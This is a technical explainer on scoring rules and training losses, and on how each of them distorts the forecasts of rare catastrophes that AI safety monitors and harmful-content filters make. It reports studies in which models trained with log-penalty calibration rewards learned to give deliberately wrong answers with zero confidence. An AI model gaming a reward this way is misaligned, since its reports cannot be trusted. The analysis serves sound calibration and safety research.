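If a monitor forecasts only whether a catastrophe will happen, focal loss with γ = 2 turns a true probability of 0.001 into a forecast of 0.073, which is 73 times too high. If the model also distinguishes success from routine failure, the best forecast for the server changes is about 0.69 for success, 0.30 for routine failure and 0.003 for catastrophe. Catastrophe is then overstated only by a factor of three, so the error depends on how the developer groups the outcomes. With two outcomes, the forecast is always too close to one half, but with hundreds of classes and no likely outcome, it can be too confident.

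In experiments on images, Charoenphakdee and colleagues sometimes found better calibration with focal loss than with log loss. Large networks trained on little data tend to be overconfident, and the bias of focal loss partly cancels this. The best γ was zero for their smallest network and two for their largest, rising to three when they trained the largest on a tenth of the data. These results are little evidence that the two errors would also cancel for a rare catastrophe, because the images were common ones. In further tests, log loss gave better calibration than uncorrected focal loss on most of 30 data sets.

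### When class weights stop working

The correction for class weights assumes that the weights affected the model. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that this effect can disappear in neural networks that fit their training data perfectly. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favour of either class. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, networks with very different weights gave similar answers.

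Log loss on a correctly classified example is about e^(−m), where m is the margin, the log-odds in favour of the correct label. Multiplying the loss by 256 gives e^(−(m − 5.5)), which is equivalent to reducing the margin by 5.5. This matters when margins are small, but a network that can classify every training example correctly can keep reducing the loss by increasing its margins, and a difference of 5.5 eventually becomes negligible. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a linear classifier trained this way approaches the boundary farthest from the nearest examples of each class, and the position of that boundary doesn't depend on the loss weights.

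Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained mathematically why the effect of importance weighting fades in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) summarises later theory as showing that weights can still affect how well a model generalises if training stops after a finite number of steps. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the earlier experiments and also found that the effect faded.

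The effect of reweighting can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, while developers usually train such a model for three or four. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so limits the margins, preserved some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples of one class from the training set continued to affect the predictions even when reweighting did not.

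The developer of a safety monitor could mistakenly correct for weights that no longer have any effect. If the developer gives catastrophes 100 times the weight of other outcomes, trains until the weights stop mattering, and then divides the forecast odds by 100, the correction itself would make the odds 100 times too low. Byrd and Lipton measured which label the networks chose, not how accurate their probabilities were, so a developer would need to check calibration on separate data before applying any correction.

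Liu's results show that this could happen in practice. Class weights that should have balanced the two classes raised the average calibration error only from 0.052 to 0.058. Duplicating events, which is equivalent to weighting them, also raised the error only slightly, to 0.064. This counts against Liu's conclusion that the harm comes from changing the data rather than from reweighting the loss. The study's random forests had no limit on tree depth, so they could fit the training data very closely, which may explain why neither method had much effect.

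### Filters for harmful content

Companies use classifiers to decide whether a message or a model's answer is safe to show. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists this among the decisions that need a fast and well-calibrated answer. If the training data contain a much larger share of harmful messages than real traffic does, the filter's probabilities will be too high unless someone corrects them, as in the medical studies. A threshold set on the training data would then block many harmless messages. An operator may raise the threshold, which works if the filter ranks messages correctly, but the filter's output still won't be an accurate probability of harm.

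New kinds of attack can cause the opposite error, because a filter may assign a low probability of harm to a harmful message unlike anything in its training data. Corrections based on the overall rate of harm will not fix this.

Checking such a filter takes a lot of labelled traffic, because a reliable estimate needs roughly 100 events among messages with similar forecasts, not just 100 across all traffic.

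### Fine-tuning losses that discount unlikely tokens

Developers usually adapt a language model to a task by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it with log loss on examples of good answers. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) notes that log loss corrects the model most when it gave a low probability to a token in the example. This helps the model learn about rare outcomes, but some unlikely tokens are mistakes or arbitrary choices of wording, so several recent methods give unlikely tokens less weight.

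*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduced one called dynamic fine-tuning, or DFT. It multiplies the log loss on each token by the probability q that the model gave that token, and treats the multiplier as a constant when calculating the gradient. Since the derivative of ln q is 1/q times the derivative of q, the two factors cancel:

q × ∇(−ln q) = −∇q

DFT therefore follows the gradient of −q. For two outcomes, this is the absolute loss from the first section, apart from a constant. That rule is not proper, because its expected loss, −Σ pᵢqᵢ, is lowest when the model gives all the probability to the most likely outcome. In the server example, a model trained with DFT for long enough would give success a probability of one and catastrophe a probability of zero, even with unlimited data that included catastrophes.

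A catastrophe in the data would do little to stop this. If the model had given it a probability of 0.000001, DFT would push its logit up by only about 0.000001, compared with almost 1 under log loss.

*GFT* (2026) uses a similar multiplier, but only for tokens whose probability is below a threshold. This protects forecasts of common outcomes but still drives forecasts of rare ones to zero. The table shows the forecast that minimises expected loss in the server example under each objective, with a threshold of 0.01 for *GFT*'s rule.

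| Objective | Success | Routine failure | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Log loss with catastrophes weighted 100 times | 0.819 | 0.090 | 0.091 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| DFT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Log loss discounted below 0.01, as in *GFT* | 0.901 | 0.099 | 0 |

All five objectives are local, yet their forecasts for catastrophe range from zero to 91 times the true probability. Unweighted log loss is the only proper one, and the only one whose forecast matches the true probability. Developers worried about understated catastrophes should therefore check whether their objective is still proper before blaming locality.

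Real fine-tuning would rarely reach the extremes in the table, because it usually stops much earlier and other parts of the training can offset the effect. These methods are designed to improve answers, not to produce accurate probabilities. If a question has one correct answer, concentrating probability on it may be useful. The same objective would be a poor choice for a world model, which has to predict occasional failures.

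ProFit, described in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, ignores some unlikely tokens completely, so an example containing a rare outcome may do nothing to raise that outcome's probability. *PriFT* (2026) distinguishes methods that rely on the token's probability from those that also use the model's overall uncertainty. EAFT, one of the latter, reduces the loss mainly when the model was confident and the example contradicted it, as when a catastrophe follows a command the model had predicted would be safe.

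*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that probability or loss alone cannot reliably distinguish difficult steps in an argument from noise. It also describes methods designed to keep probability on alternatives. One strengthens the gradients on uncertain tokens, and another raises the probability of the correct token while preserving the relative probabilities of the others. In the server example, the second method would keep the ratio between the probabilities of routine failure and catastrophe the same during fine-tuning on successes. But if the original model understated catastrophe relative to routine failure, that error would remain.

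## What happens when a scoring rule is used as a reinforcement learning reward?

Developers now train language models to give good probability estimates in their answers. They score each stated probability once the outcome is known and use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Most of these forecasts concern a single yes-or-no event, for which every scoring rule is local, so the important differences between rules are how much weight they give to small probabilities and whether their penalties have an upper limit.

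### The training loop

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The model receives a yes-or-no question and news headlines from before a chosen date.
2. It writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability q.
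3. The training program looks up the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.
4. The answer earns a reward of −(q − y)². This squared error is half the two-outcome Brier score as defined earlier.
5. The algorithm compares the reward with a baseline, often the average for several answers to the same question, and makes better answers more likely.

Because the Brier score is strictly proper, the expected reward is highest when q equals the event's true probability.

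In ordinary training with log loss, if a catastrophe happens that the model considered nearly impossible, the gradient pushing up its logit has a magnitude of almost 1. But in reinforcement learning, the model writes its probability as text, and it learns that a higher number would have been better only if one of its sampled answers contains a higher number. If every answer in a group gives catastrophe a probability of 0.000001, they all earn the same reward under any scoring rule, so comparing them teaches the model nothing, even if the catastrophe happens.

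### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model trained this way loses nothing by guessing and claiming to be certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state its confidence q as well, and subtract a Brier penalty:

reward = y − (q − y)²

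Suppose a model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is correct, and receives the reward y − (q − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals the true probability p that the answer is correct, because the penalty (q − y)² is a proper scoring rule and the added y does not depend on q. When q = p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p), so the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so among honestly rated answers, the one most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward.

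Log loss satisfies the first part but not the second. With a log penalty, the expected reward for an honestly rated answer is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The expected reward is negative whenever the probability p that the answer is correct is between zero and about 0.65. If a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward for giving it is −0.19. The model would get 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

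A larger reward λ for correct answers solves the problem only if λ is at least the penalty for a correct answer minus the penalty for a wrong one, at every confidence level q. For the Brier penalty, this difference is 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1. For log loss, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite λ is large enough.

Damani and colleagues compared their reward with the usual one on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Their reward cut expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On six data sets unlike the HotpotQA training data, it fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large.

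They also tested the log penalty. In an artificial task where the model had to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, which resulted in perfect calibration but zero accuracy. On HotpotQA, the log penalty didn't cause this collapse, and the results were only slightly worse than with the Brier penalty.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the collapse on practical data sets too, using a smaller model. With the log penalty, accuracy on one set of mathematics problems fell to almost zero, from between 39% and 53% depending on difficulty. On a version of HotpotQA with some of the relevant paragraphs removed, accuracy fell from 63% to 20% on easy questions and from 21% to 2% on hard ones. Doubling the Brier penalty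 without raising the reward for correct answers caused similar failures, so a bounded rule is safe only if that reward is large enough.

Tan and colleagues also show that an unbounded penalty can be safe if the bonus for a correct answer varies with confidence. One of their designs gives an answer with confidence q a reward of q if it is correct and q + ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as q approaches one, but the expected reward for an honest answer still rises with p.

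Their general condition rules out infinite total weight near zero, which log loss has, but allows it near one, so the wording of a question about risk could matter. Suppose the model answers that a server change will not destroy the data, which has probability 0.999, and states a confidence of 0.999999. Under this design, the overstatement lowers expected reward by 0.0059, the same as under log loss. If the model instead answers that the change will destroy the data and states a confidence of 0.000001 instead of 0.001, the error lowers expected reward by only 0.0000005.

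Log loss may still be suitable for a monitor that forecasts whether someone else's command will cause a catastrophe, because the monitor cannot improve its score by choosing a different event to forecast.

### Log rewards with a floor

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a log reward and prevents deliberate wrong answers in another way, by treating the model's answer as fixed once it is given and training only the stated confidence. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, expected calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and accuracy did not change.

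Bani-Harouni and colleagues treat any confidence below 0.001 as 0.001 to avoid an infinite penalty at zero. Such a floor gives all values below it the same score, but they argue that this drawback is negligible if the floor is low enough. That is reasonable for general-knowledge questions, but in the server example a forecast of 0.000001 would earn the same reward as the correct forecast of 0.001.

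The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, a scale even coarser than the floor, so it can say 0% or 10% but nothing in between. With this floor and scale, stating zero earns the highest expected reward whenever the true probability is below about 2.2%.

A floor can do more harm when there are three or more outcomes. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AlphaBet* that a log reward with a floor is then no longer exactly proper. Suppose the loss is −ln qᵢ, with any qᵢ below 0.001 replaced by 0.001. In the server example, a forecaster could lower the probability of catastrophe from 0.001 to zero without increasing the loss when a catastrophe happens. Moving that 0.001 to success and routine failure would reduce the loss when either of those happens. The best forecast would therefore give catastrophe a probability of zero, as it would for any catastrophe with a true probability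 below about 0.0027. For a yes-or-no event, a developer can avoid this by clipping the forecast itself, so that the two probabilities still add up to one.

### Training on real forecasting questions

On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, an ensemble of seven forecasts from the model that Turtel and colleagues trained in 2025 had an average squared error of 0.190. This was better than the 0.202 for o1, then one of OpenAI's leading reasoning models, but worse than the 0.151 for the market's own prices.

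An earlier version, trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), made far too many extreme forecasts. GRPO is a common algorithm that takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for a group of answers, and divides by the group's standard deviation. About 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, it wrote that the chance was "almost zero" and then gave a forecast of 0.000. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme.

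Ye and colleagues explain why the division distorts forecasts. In large groups, it has roughly the same effect as replacing the true probability of each outcome k with one proportional to

pₖ / σₖ

where σₖ is the standard deviation that the rewards would have if outcome k happened. For a rare event, forecasts that are all close to zero earn almost identical rewards when nothing happens. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation magnifies the differences, and these favour the lowest forecast.

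The size of the distortion follows from the weight function of a two-outcome rule. If the sampled forecasts are all close to q, the rewards vary q/(1 − q) times as much when the event does not happen as when it does. This ratio is the same for every smooth proper rule, because the weight at q cancels. The training therefore aims for odds equal to the true odds multiplied by the stated odds. A model that correctly gives catastrophe a probability of 0.001 is pushed towards about 0.000001, and the target falls further as the forecast does. (This ignores the small constant that developers add to avoid dividing by zero.)

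Replacing the Brier reward with a log reward would not solve this problem. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that the division caused overconfidence with a log reward too. Ye and colleagues trained models with each reward. With either one, dividing by the standard deviation worsened both the Brier and log scores but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct. Some of their questions had more than two outcomes, where locality could make a difference, but they designed the experiment to test the division rather than to compare the rules.

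Repeated training on the same questions also leads to extreme forecasts, because a model that memorises the outcomes earns the most reward by stating 0 or 1. For this reason, Turtel and colleagues used each question only once. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends stopping training early, and *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on a live stream of questions whose outcomes nobody knows when the model answers.

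*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of rewards. The team trained the same 120-billion-parameter model with each of five strictly proper rules on 7,076 questions about news events, without dividing by the standard deviation, and tested it on 965 others.

| Reward | Average log loss | Average squared error | Expected calibration error |
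|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8, 8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 |
| No training | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 |

The log and Brier rewards each did best on their own score, but the differences were small and could be partly due to chance, since the comparison used one training run per rule.

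The two beta rules belong to the family that Buja and colleagues proposed for tailoring. Beta(2, 8) emphasises moderately low probabilities. Its weight function is proportional to t(1 − t)⁷, which peaks at t = 1/8 and falls to zero as t approaches zero. Even without a floor, it would penalise the understated server forecast about 80 times less than the Brier reward does, so a developer who chose it to make a model more careful about catastrophes would get the opposite result.

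### The reward for getting a rare harm right

If the true probability of a catastrophe is 0.001, stating 0.000001 instead lowers the expected Brier reward by only about one millionth. The algorithm compares the rewards that answers receive after each outcome, not their expected rewards, and the next table shows how much those rewards differ. In the first two rows, the two answers give catastrophe probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001. The last row is an ordinary question on which the answers are 0.6 and 0.4.

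| Outcome | Better answer | Brier reward | Log reward | Log reward with a floor of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Catastrophe | 0.001 | 0.002 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Ordinary event happens | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Under the Brier reward, a catastrophe produces a hundredth of the signal of an ordinary question, and it happens once in a thousand attempts. All the questions train the same model, so updates from ordinary questions can easily outweigh this signal. Under the log reward, the catastrophe produces 17 times as much signal as an ordinary question, but with the floor it produces none.

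Developers have practical reasons for avoiding large penalties. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which trains a model to search for evidence before forecasting, uses the Brier reward partly because its limited range makes the updates less noisy. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines the Brier reward with a reward for correctness, as Damani and colleagues do. In the 2026 comparison by Turtel and colleagues, the floor of 0.001 applied to all five rules. It also ensured that the worst possible forecast scored −6.9, which is better than the −8 given to an answer with no readable probability.

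None of these studies' main results shows whether a model's stated probabilities are accurate below 1%. As the previous section explained, calibration error calculated from ten bins is almost no help in judging accuracy in that range. *Do Your Own Research* excludes rare events because it keeps only questions with market probabilities between 0.10 and 0.90. The test sets are also far too small. Even if all 965 questions in the 2026 comparison had concerned events with a probability of 0.001, only about one would have happened.

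A lower floor would restore some of the missing signal and require only a modestly larger reward for correct answers. Tan and colleagues found no sign of deliberate wrong answers when they used a log penalty scaled to be safe for confidences above 1/203. At that floor, the condition derived by Damani and colleagues requires the reward for a correct answer to be at least ln 202 (about 5.3) times the coefficient of the log penalty. Lowering the floor to one in a million raises the required multiple to 13.8.

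## What do scoring rules that look at the whole forecast add?

The Brier score depends on the whole forecast, but it treats every wrong outcome as equally wrong. Other rules of this kind also use the order of the outcomes or the distances between them. When a server change almost destroys a company's data, such a rule can give a better score to a forecaster who expected serious trouble than to one who expected none, even if both gave the near-miss the same probability.

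### Credit for being close

Suppose engineers grade server changes on five levels of severity: no harm, a slowdown, an outage, a near-miss (the change destroys the main copy of the data but a backup survives), and permanent data loss. Let Qₖ be the forecast probability that the severity is at most k, and let Yₖ be 1 if the actual severity is at most k and 0 otherwise. The ranked probability score is

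RPS = Σ (Qₖ − Yₖ)², added up over k = 1 to 4

Each term is the squared error of a forecast for one yes-or-no question, "will the severity be at most k?" Squared error is strictly proper for each question, and the four cumulative probabilities determine the whole forecast, so the total is strictly proper too.

The next table shows how three forecasts score when a near-miss, level 4, happens.

| Forecast | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Log loss | Brier score | RPS |
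|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly no harm | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.55 | 2.18 |
| Mostly outage | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.55 | 0.83 |
| Mostly data loss | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 3.00 | 1.55 | 0.68 |

Log loss gives the forecasts the same score because each gave the near-miss a probability of 0.05. The Brier score does too, because the forecasts contain the same five numbers in a different order. Only the ranked probability score distinguishes the forecaster who was off by three levels from the two who were off by one.

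scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the guide to a software package for evaluating forecasts, argues for this kind of credit with three ordered categories. If the third one happens, a forecaster who was certain of the second arguably deserves a better score than one who was certain of the first. There is some evidence that the extra information is useful. Machete reports that when Boero and colleagues (2011) compared individual forecasters of British inflation, the ranked score told them apart better than the Brier score did, which Boero and colleagues attributed to its sensitivity to distance.

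### When near-misses are informative

The ranked score gives a forecast credit for putting probability near the actual outcome, but a model can't learn from that credit how likely a catastrophe is. If the records of 10,000 changes contain ten near-misses and no permanent data loss, a fully flexible model trained on them with the ranked score will still give permanent data loss a probability of zero, as it would under any strictly proper rule.

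To learn about permanent data loss from near-misses, the model needs an assumption that connects the two. For example, its designer might assume that each level of severity is a tenth as common as the one below. Ten near-misses in 10,000 changes would then suggest about one permanent data loss in 10,000. But log loss would lead to much the same estimate, because the assumption is part of the model, not the scoring rule.

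The ranked score is more useful for choosing between imperfect models when the test data contain a few near-misses and no catastrophes. It rewards a model that forecast serious trouble before each near-miss, even if the model got the exact level wrong. If near-misses and catastrophes have the same causes, that model is probably better at forecasting catastrophes too.

The credit is misleading if the causes differ. An intruder who deliberately destroys the data and every backup belongs at level 5, but skill in predicting the damage from faulty commands is little evidence of skill in predicting such attacks. The numbering also treats the step from an outage to a near-miss as equal to the step from a near-miss to permanent loss. Designers can weight the steps differently, but they first need a scale on which the differences are meaningful.

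### From levels to distances

When the outcome is a number, such as hours of downtime, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) replaces the sum over levels with an integral over thresholds t:

CRPS = ∫ (Q(t) − Y(t))² dt = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) explains the two terms of the second form. The first measures how far the forecast was from the outcome, and on its own it would encourage putting all the probability at one point. The second rewards the forecaster for expressing uncertainty. If the forecast is a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error.

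The energy score extends this to outcomes with several dimensions, such as the readings of many sensors:

ES = E‖X − y‖^β − ½E‖X − X′‖^β

The double bars denote straight-line distance, and β is usually 1. The score is strictly proper for β between 0 and 2 (for distributions with finite average distances), but not for β = 2, where the forecast's spread cancels out and the score is just the squared distance between the forecast's mean and the outcome. A forecast could then omit a catastrophe without worsening its score, as long as it shifted its other outcomes enough to keep the mean the same.

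Kernel scores are more general still. They use a function k(x, x′), called a kernel, that measures how similar two outcomes are:

½k(y, y) + ½E k(X, X′) − E k(X, y)

If k is 1 for identical outcomes and 0 for different ones, this is half the Brier score. A designer could instead choose a kernel that treats data theft and data loss as similar to each other and unlike a slowdown, without putting all three on one scale.

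These scores are popular for training mainly because developers can estimate them from samples, as *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. Many models can generate possible outcomes but can't calculate the probability of any particular one, which log loss requires. For this reason, *ESP* (2026) uses the energy score to train a model that generates robot actions.

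Sampling makes rare outcomes harder to learn. If a model gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.001 and draws eight samples for each training example, fewer than 1% of the examples will have a catastrophe among their samples. When the observed outcome is a catastrophe, the energy score with β = 1 pulls every sample towards it with the same strength, however far away the sample is. Unlike log loss, it doesn't correct the model more strongly for a surprising outcome than for a routine one.

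### The cost of omitting a catastrophe

At each threshold, the expected squared error exceeds its minimum by the squared error in the cumulative probability. If P is the true cumulative probability, then

excess RPS = Σ (Qₖ − Pₖ)²

and the excess CRPS is the corresponding integral. Suppose the true probabilities of the five severity levels are 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.009 and 0.001. The table compares two ways of understating data loss a thousandfold with a small error about common outcomes.

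| Error in the forecast | Excess log loss | Excess Brier score | Excess RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data loss lowered to 0.000001, near-miss raised | 0.0060 | 0.000002 | 0.000001 |
| Data loss lowered to 0.000001, no harm raised | 0.0059 | 0.000002 | 0.000004 |
| One percentage point moved from no harm to slowdown | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

Log loss penalizes almost ignoring data loss about seven times as heavily as the error about slowdowns, while the ranked score penalizes it 25 to 100 times less heavily than that error. Under the ranked score, removing a probability of 0.001 from the end of the scale adds a penalty of only about one millionth for each threshold it crosses. Replacing log loss with the ranked score would therefore make the model less sensitive to a missing catastrophe.

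Measuring outcomes in money helps somewhat, because catastrophes then lie far from everything else. Suppose a change has a 0.001 chance of causing a $1,000,000 loss and otherwise costs almost nothing. A forecast that omits the loss has an excess CRPS of about 0.001² × $1,000,000, or $1, even though it understates the expected cost by $1,000. Omitting a 0.0001 chance of a $10,000,000 loss understates the expected cost by the same amount but adds only $0.10 to the CRPS. The penalty is proportional to the size of the loss but to the square of its probability, so among dangers with the same expected cost, omitting the rarest is penalized least. The threshold-weighted CRPS lets designers give extreme thresholds more weight.

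### Du's argument for locality

Du argues that non-local rules can favour the wrong forecast even when they are strictly proper. Du's main example compares two forecasts with the same two-peaked shape but different centres. For instance, suppose forecast A puts the time needed to restore the servers at about one hour or about five, and forecast B puts it at about three hours or about seven. Each splits its probability equally between its two peaks, and each peak is spread evenly over an hour. The job takes exactly three hours.

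Forecast B gave a probability of one half to the hour around the outcome, and forecast A gave it zero. Log loss is therefore infinite for A and 0.69 for B. But A has the lower, and so better, CRPS, at 0.92 compared with 1.04 for B. For a given forecast, the CRPS is lowest when the outcome falls at the forecast's median, however little probability the forecast put there. The outcome, three hours, was at A's median, in the middle of its empty gap.

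This can distort training as well as rankings. Suppose the job always takes three hours, and a developer can move the centre of a two-peaked forecast but not change its shape. Tuning the centre with the CRPS would leave three hours in the gap between the two peaks. The CRPS is still strictly proper, because a forecast with all its probability at three hours would score better, but strict propriety doesn't prevent this error when the model cannot represent the true distribution.

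Du calls a scoring rule "implausible" if one forecast can give the actual outcome arbitrarily many times more probability than another and still score worse. The energy scores and the families of rules that include the Brier and spherical scores all have this property. Du believes that every non-local rule has it but does not offer a general proof.

Another objection to the CRPS is that its ranking of forecasts can change when the units change. Wind power, for example, is proportional to the cube of wind speed. In one of Du's examples, one forecast gets the better CRPS when the speed is below 11.5 and the other does when it is above, but if the same forecasts are scored on power, the switch happens at a speed of about 11.9. Similarly, if one forecaster predicts that a disaster will cost $1 million, another predicts $20 million and the true cost is $10 million, the first is closer in dollars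 and the second is closer on a logarithmic scale. Log loss avoids this problem because a change of units multiplies both forecasts' densities at the outcome by the same factor, which leaves the difference between their scores unchanged.

Defenders of distance-sensitive scores usually reply that a forecast deserves credit for probability near the outcome. Staël von Holstein proved in 1970 that the ranked score does this, in the sense that moving probability towards the outcome from either side always improves the score. Du objects that this definition of distance is restrictive. It does not cover the two-peaked example because, compared with A, forecast B has one peak closer to the outcome and one farther away.

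The statisticians Bernardo and Smith recommend local rules for pure inference, where only the probability assigned to the truth matters, but accept that non-local rules may suit practical problems such as stock control. Du answers that anyone who can describe the stakes precisely should score forecasts by those stakes directly, and that non-local scores have no clear meaning for a decision-maker.

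That last claim is too strong, because the CRPS adds up Brier scores for questions of the form "will it take longer than t hours?", and each Brier score averages the losses of operators with different costs of precaution. In the example, B is more useful to operators preparing for a delay of more than two hours, but A is more useful to those preparing for more than six, because B wrongly gave seven hours a probability of one half. A gets the better CRPS because every threshold counts equally. Equal weighting is reasonable if operators have such varied concerns, but not if they mainly need to know whether a particular outcome is possible.

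Du reports that the economist Reinhard Selten objected to log loss in 1998, arguing that using it implies a value judgement that small differences between small probabilities matter a great deal. Many operators would accept that judgement for rare catastrophes, which makes Selten's objection a reason to use log loss there.

### Combining distance with log loss

A rule can give credit for closeness and still penalise a missing catastrophe heavily. The ranked logarithmic score, which the scoringrules guide describes, applies log loss instead of squared error to each cumulative question:

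RLS = −Σ ln |Qₖ + Yₖ − 1|

This is −ln Qₖ when the severity is at most k, and −ln(1 − Qₖ) when it is higher. After the near-miss in the first table, the forecasts of mostly no harm, mostly outage and mostly data loss score 5.86, 2.51 and 1.93, the same ranking as under the RPS. But lowering the probability of data loss from 0.001 to 0.000001 and raising that of a near-miss adds 0.0059 to the expected score, compared with 0.000001 under the RPS. If the forecast gives data loss a probability of zero and it happens, the score is infinite.

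Both ranked scores are non-local, but their penalties for this error differ by a factor of about 6,000 because only one uses a logarithm.

Developers can also add an ordinary distance-sensitive score to log loss. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) proves that a weighted average of a strictly proper rule and a proper one is strictly proper, as long as the first has some weight. This holds because a wrong forecast has a higher expected loss than the true distribution under the first rule and can't have a lower one under the second. An equal mixture of log loss and the RPS would keep the infinite penalty for giving zero probability to an outcome that happens, while giving some credit for near-misses.

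### Language models trained with non-local rules

The closest experiment to a test of rare outcomes used translation models that Shao and colleagues trained in 2024. They wanted to use label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence by moving a little of the target probability from the correct token to all the others. In their example with 100 possible labels, the target is 0.901 for the correct label and 0.001 for each of the others. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 1 and the others 0 has an infinite expected log loss, but its expected Brier score is only 0.0099 worse than the best possible, and its expected spherical score only about 0.0001 worse.

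Shao and colleagues found that the smoothing could have little effect under these bounded rules. To correct this, they brought back part of log loss by adding a logarithmic penalty for any label whose probability fell below the target minimum, which kept the rule strictly proper. Across ten translation tasks, the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 33.80 to 34.49 for models fine-tuned with the Brier score and from 33.89 to 34.43 for those fine-tuned with the spherical score.

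The non-local rules did improve the generated text in other tests. Fine-tuning with the Brier score raised the English-to-German BLEU score of a model already trained with log loss from 27.61 to 28.01. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B with either non-local rule instead of log loss raised its average BLEU score by more than three points. However, during fine-tuning on the English-to-German task, the Brier and spherical scores improved while log loss became significantly worse. Falling probabilities for rare words could cause this, but the team did not measure those probabilities separately.

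Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026) later found a similar conflict in *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*. Language flows produce text by gradually turning random noise into vectors that represent tokens. The experiment trained copies of the same trained model for another 100,000 steps with either the Brier score or log loss. It then measured generative perplexity, which is low when another language model assigns high probability to the generated text, and perplexity on real text, which is the exponential of the average log loss per token. The table shows the results for models whose token vectors stayed fixed. The two real-text columns estimate perplexity by different methods, and lower is better throughout.

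| Text collection and training loss | Generated text | Real text, first method | Real text, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText, Brier score | 34.87 | 41.62 | 27.22 |
| OpenWebText, log loss | 53.59 | 38.39 | 28.29 |
| One Billion Word, Brier score | 80.08 | 55.45 | 35.36 |
| One Billion Word, log loss | 89.87 | 46.36 | 33.49 |

The Brier score led to more predictable text on both collections, but worse predictions of real text in three of the four comparisons. By the first method, the difference was about 0.08 nats per token on OpenWebText and 0.18 on One Billion Word. A model that neglected rare words could produce this pattern, since common words are easier to predict, but other changes could too. Jiang and colleagues did not break down the results by how rare the words were.

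The energy score can be used to train language models that predict vectors instead of tokens. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, compress four tokens at a time into a vector and train a model called CALM to predict the next vector. CALM can't use softmax to give each possible vector a probability because there are infinitely many, so it draws eight samples and minimises the energy score. A CALM model with 371 million parameters performed slightly worse than an ordinary model with 281 million (5.72 against 6.05, where higher is better), but took 44% less computation to train.

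That scale, BrierLM, combines Brier scores for sequences of one to four tokens. Estimating it doesn't require knowing any probabilities, only drawing two samples from the model and counting how often they match the real text and each other. Across ordinary models trained with log loss, BrierLM had a correlation of −0.97 with log loss, so it measures their overall quality well. But the Brier score hardly changes when a model drops a rare outcome, and a model trained with the energy score might drop more rare outcomes than those ordinary models do.

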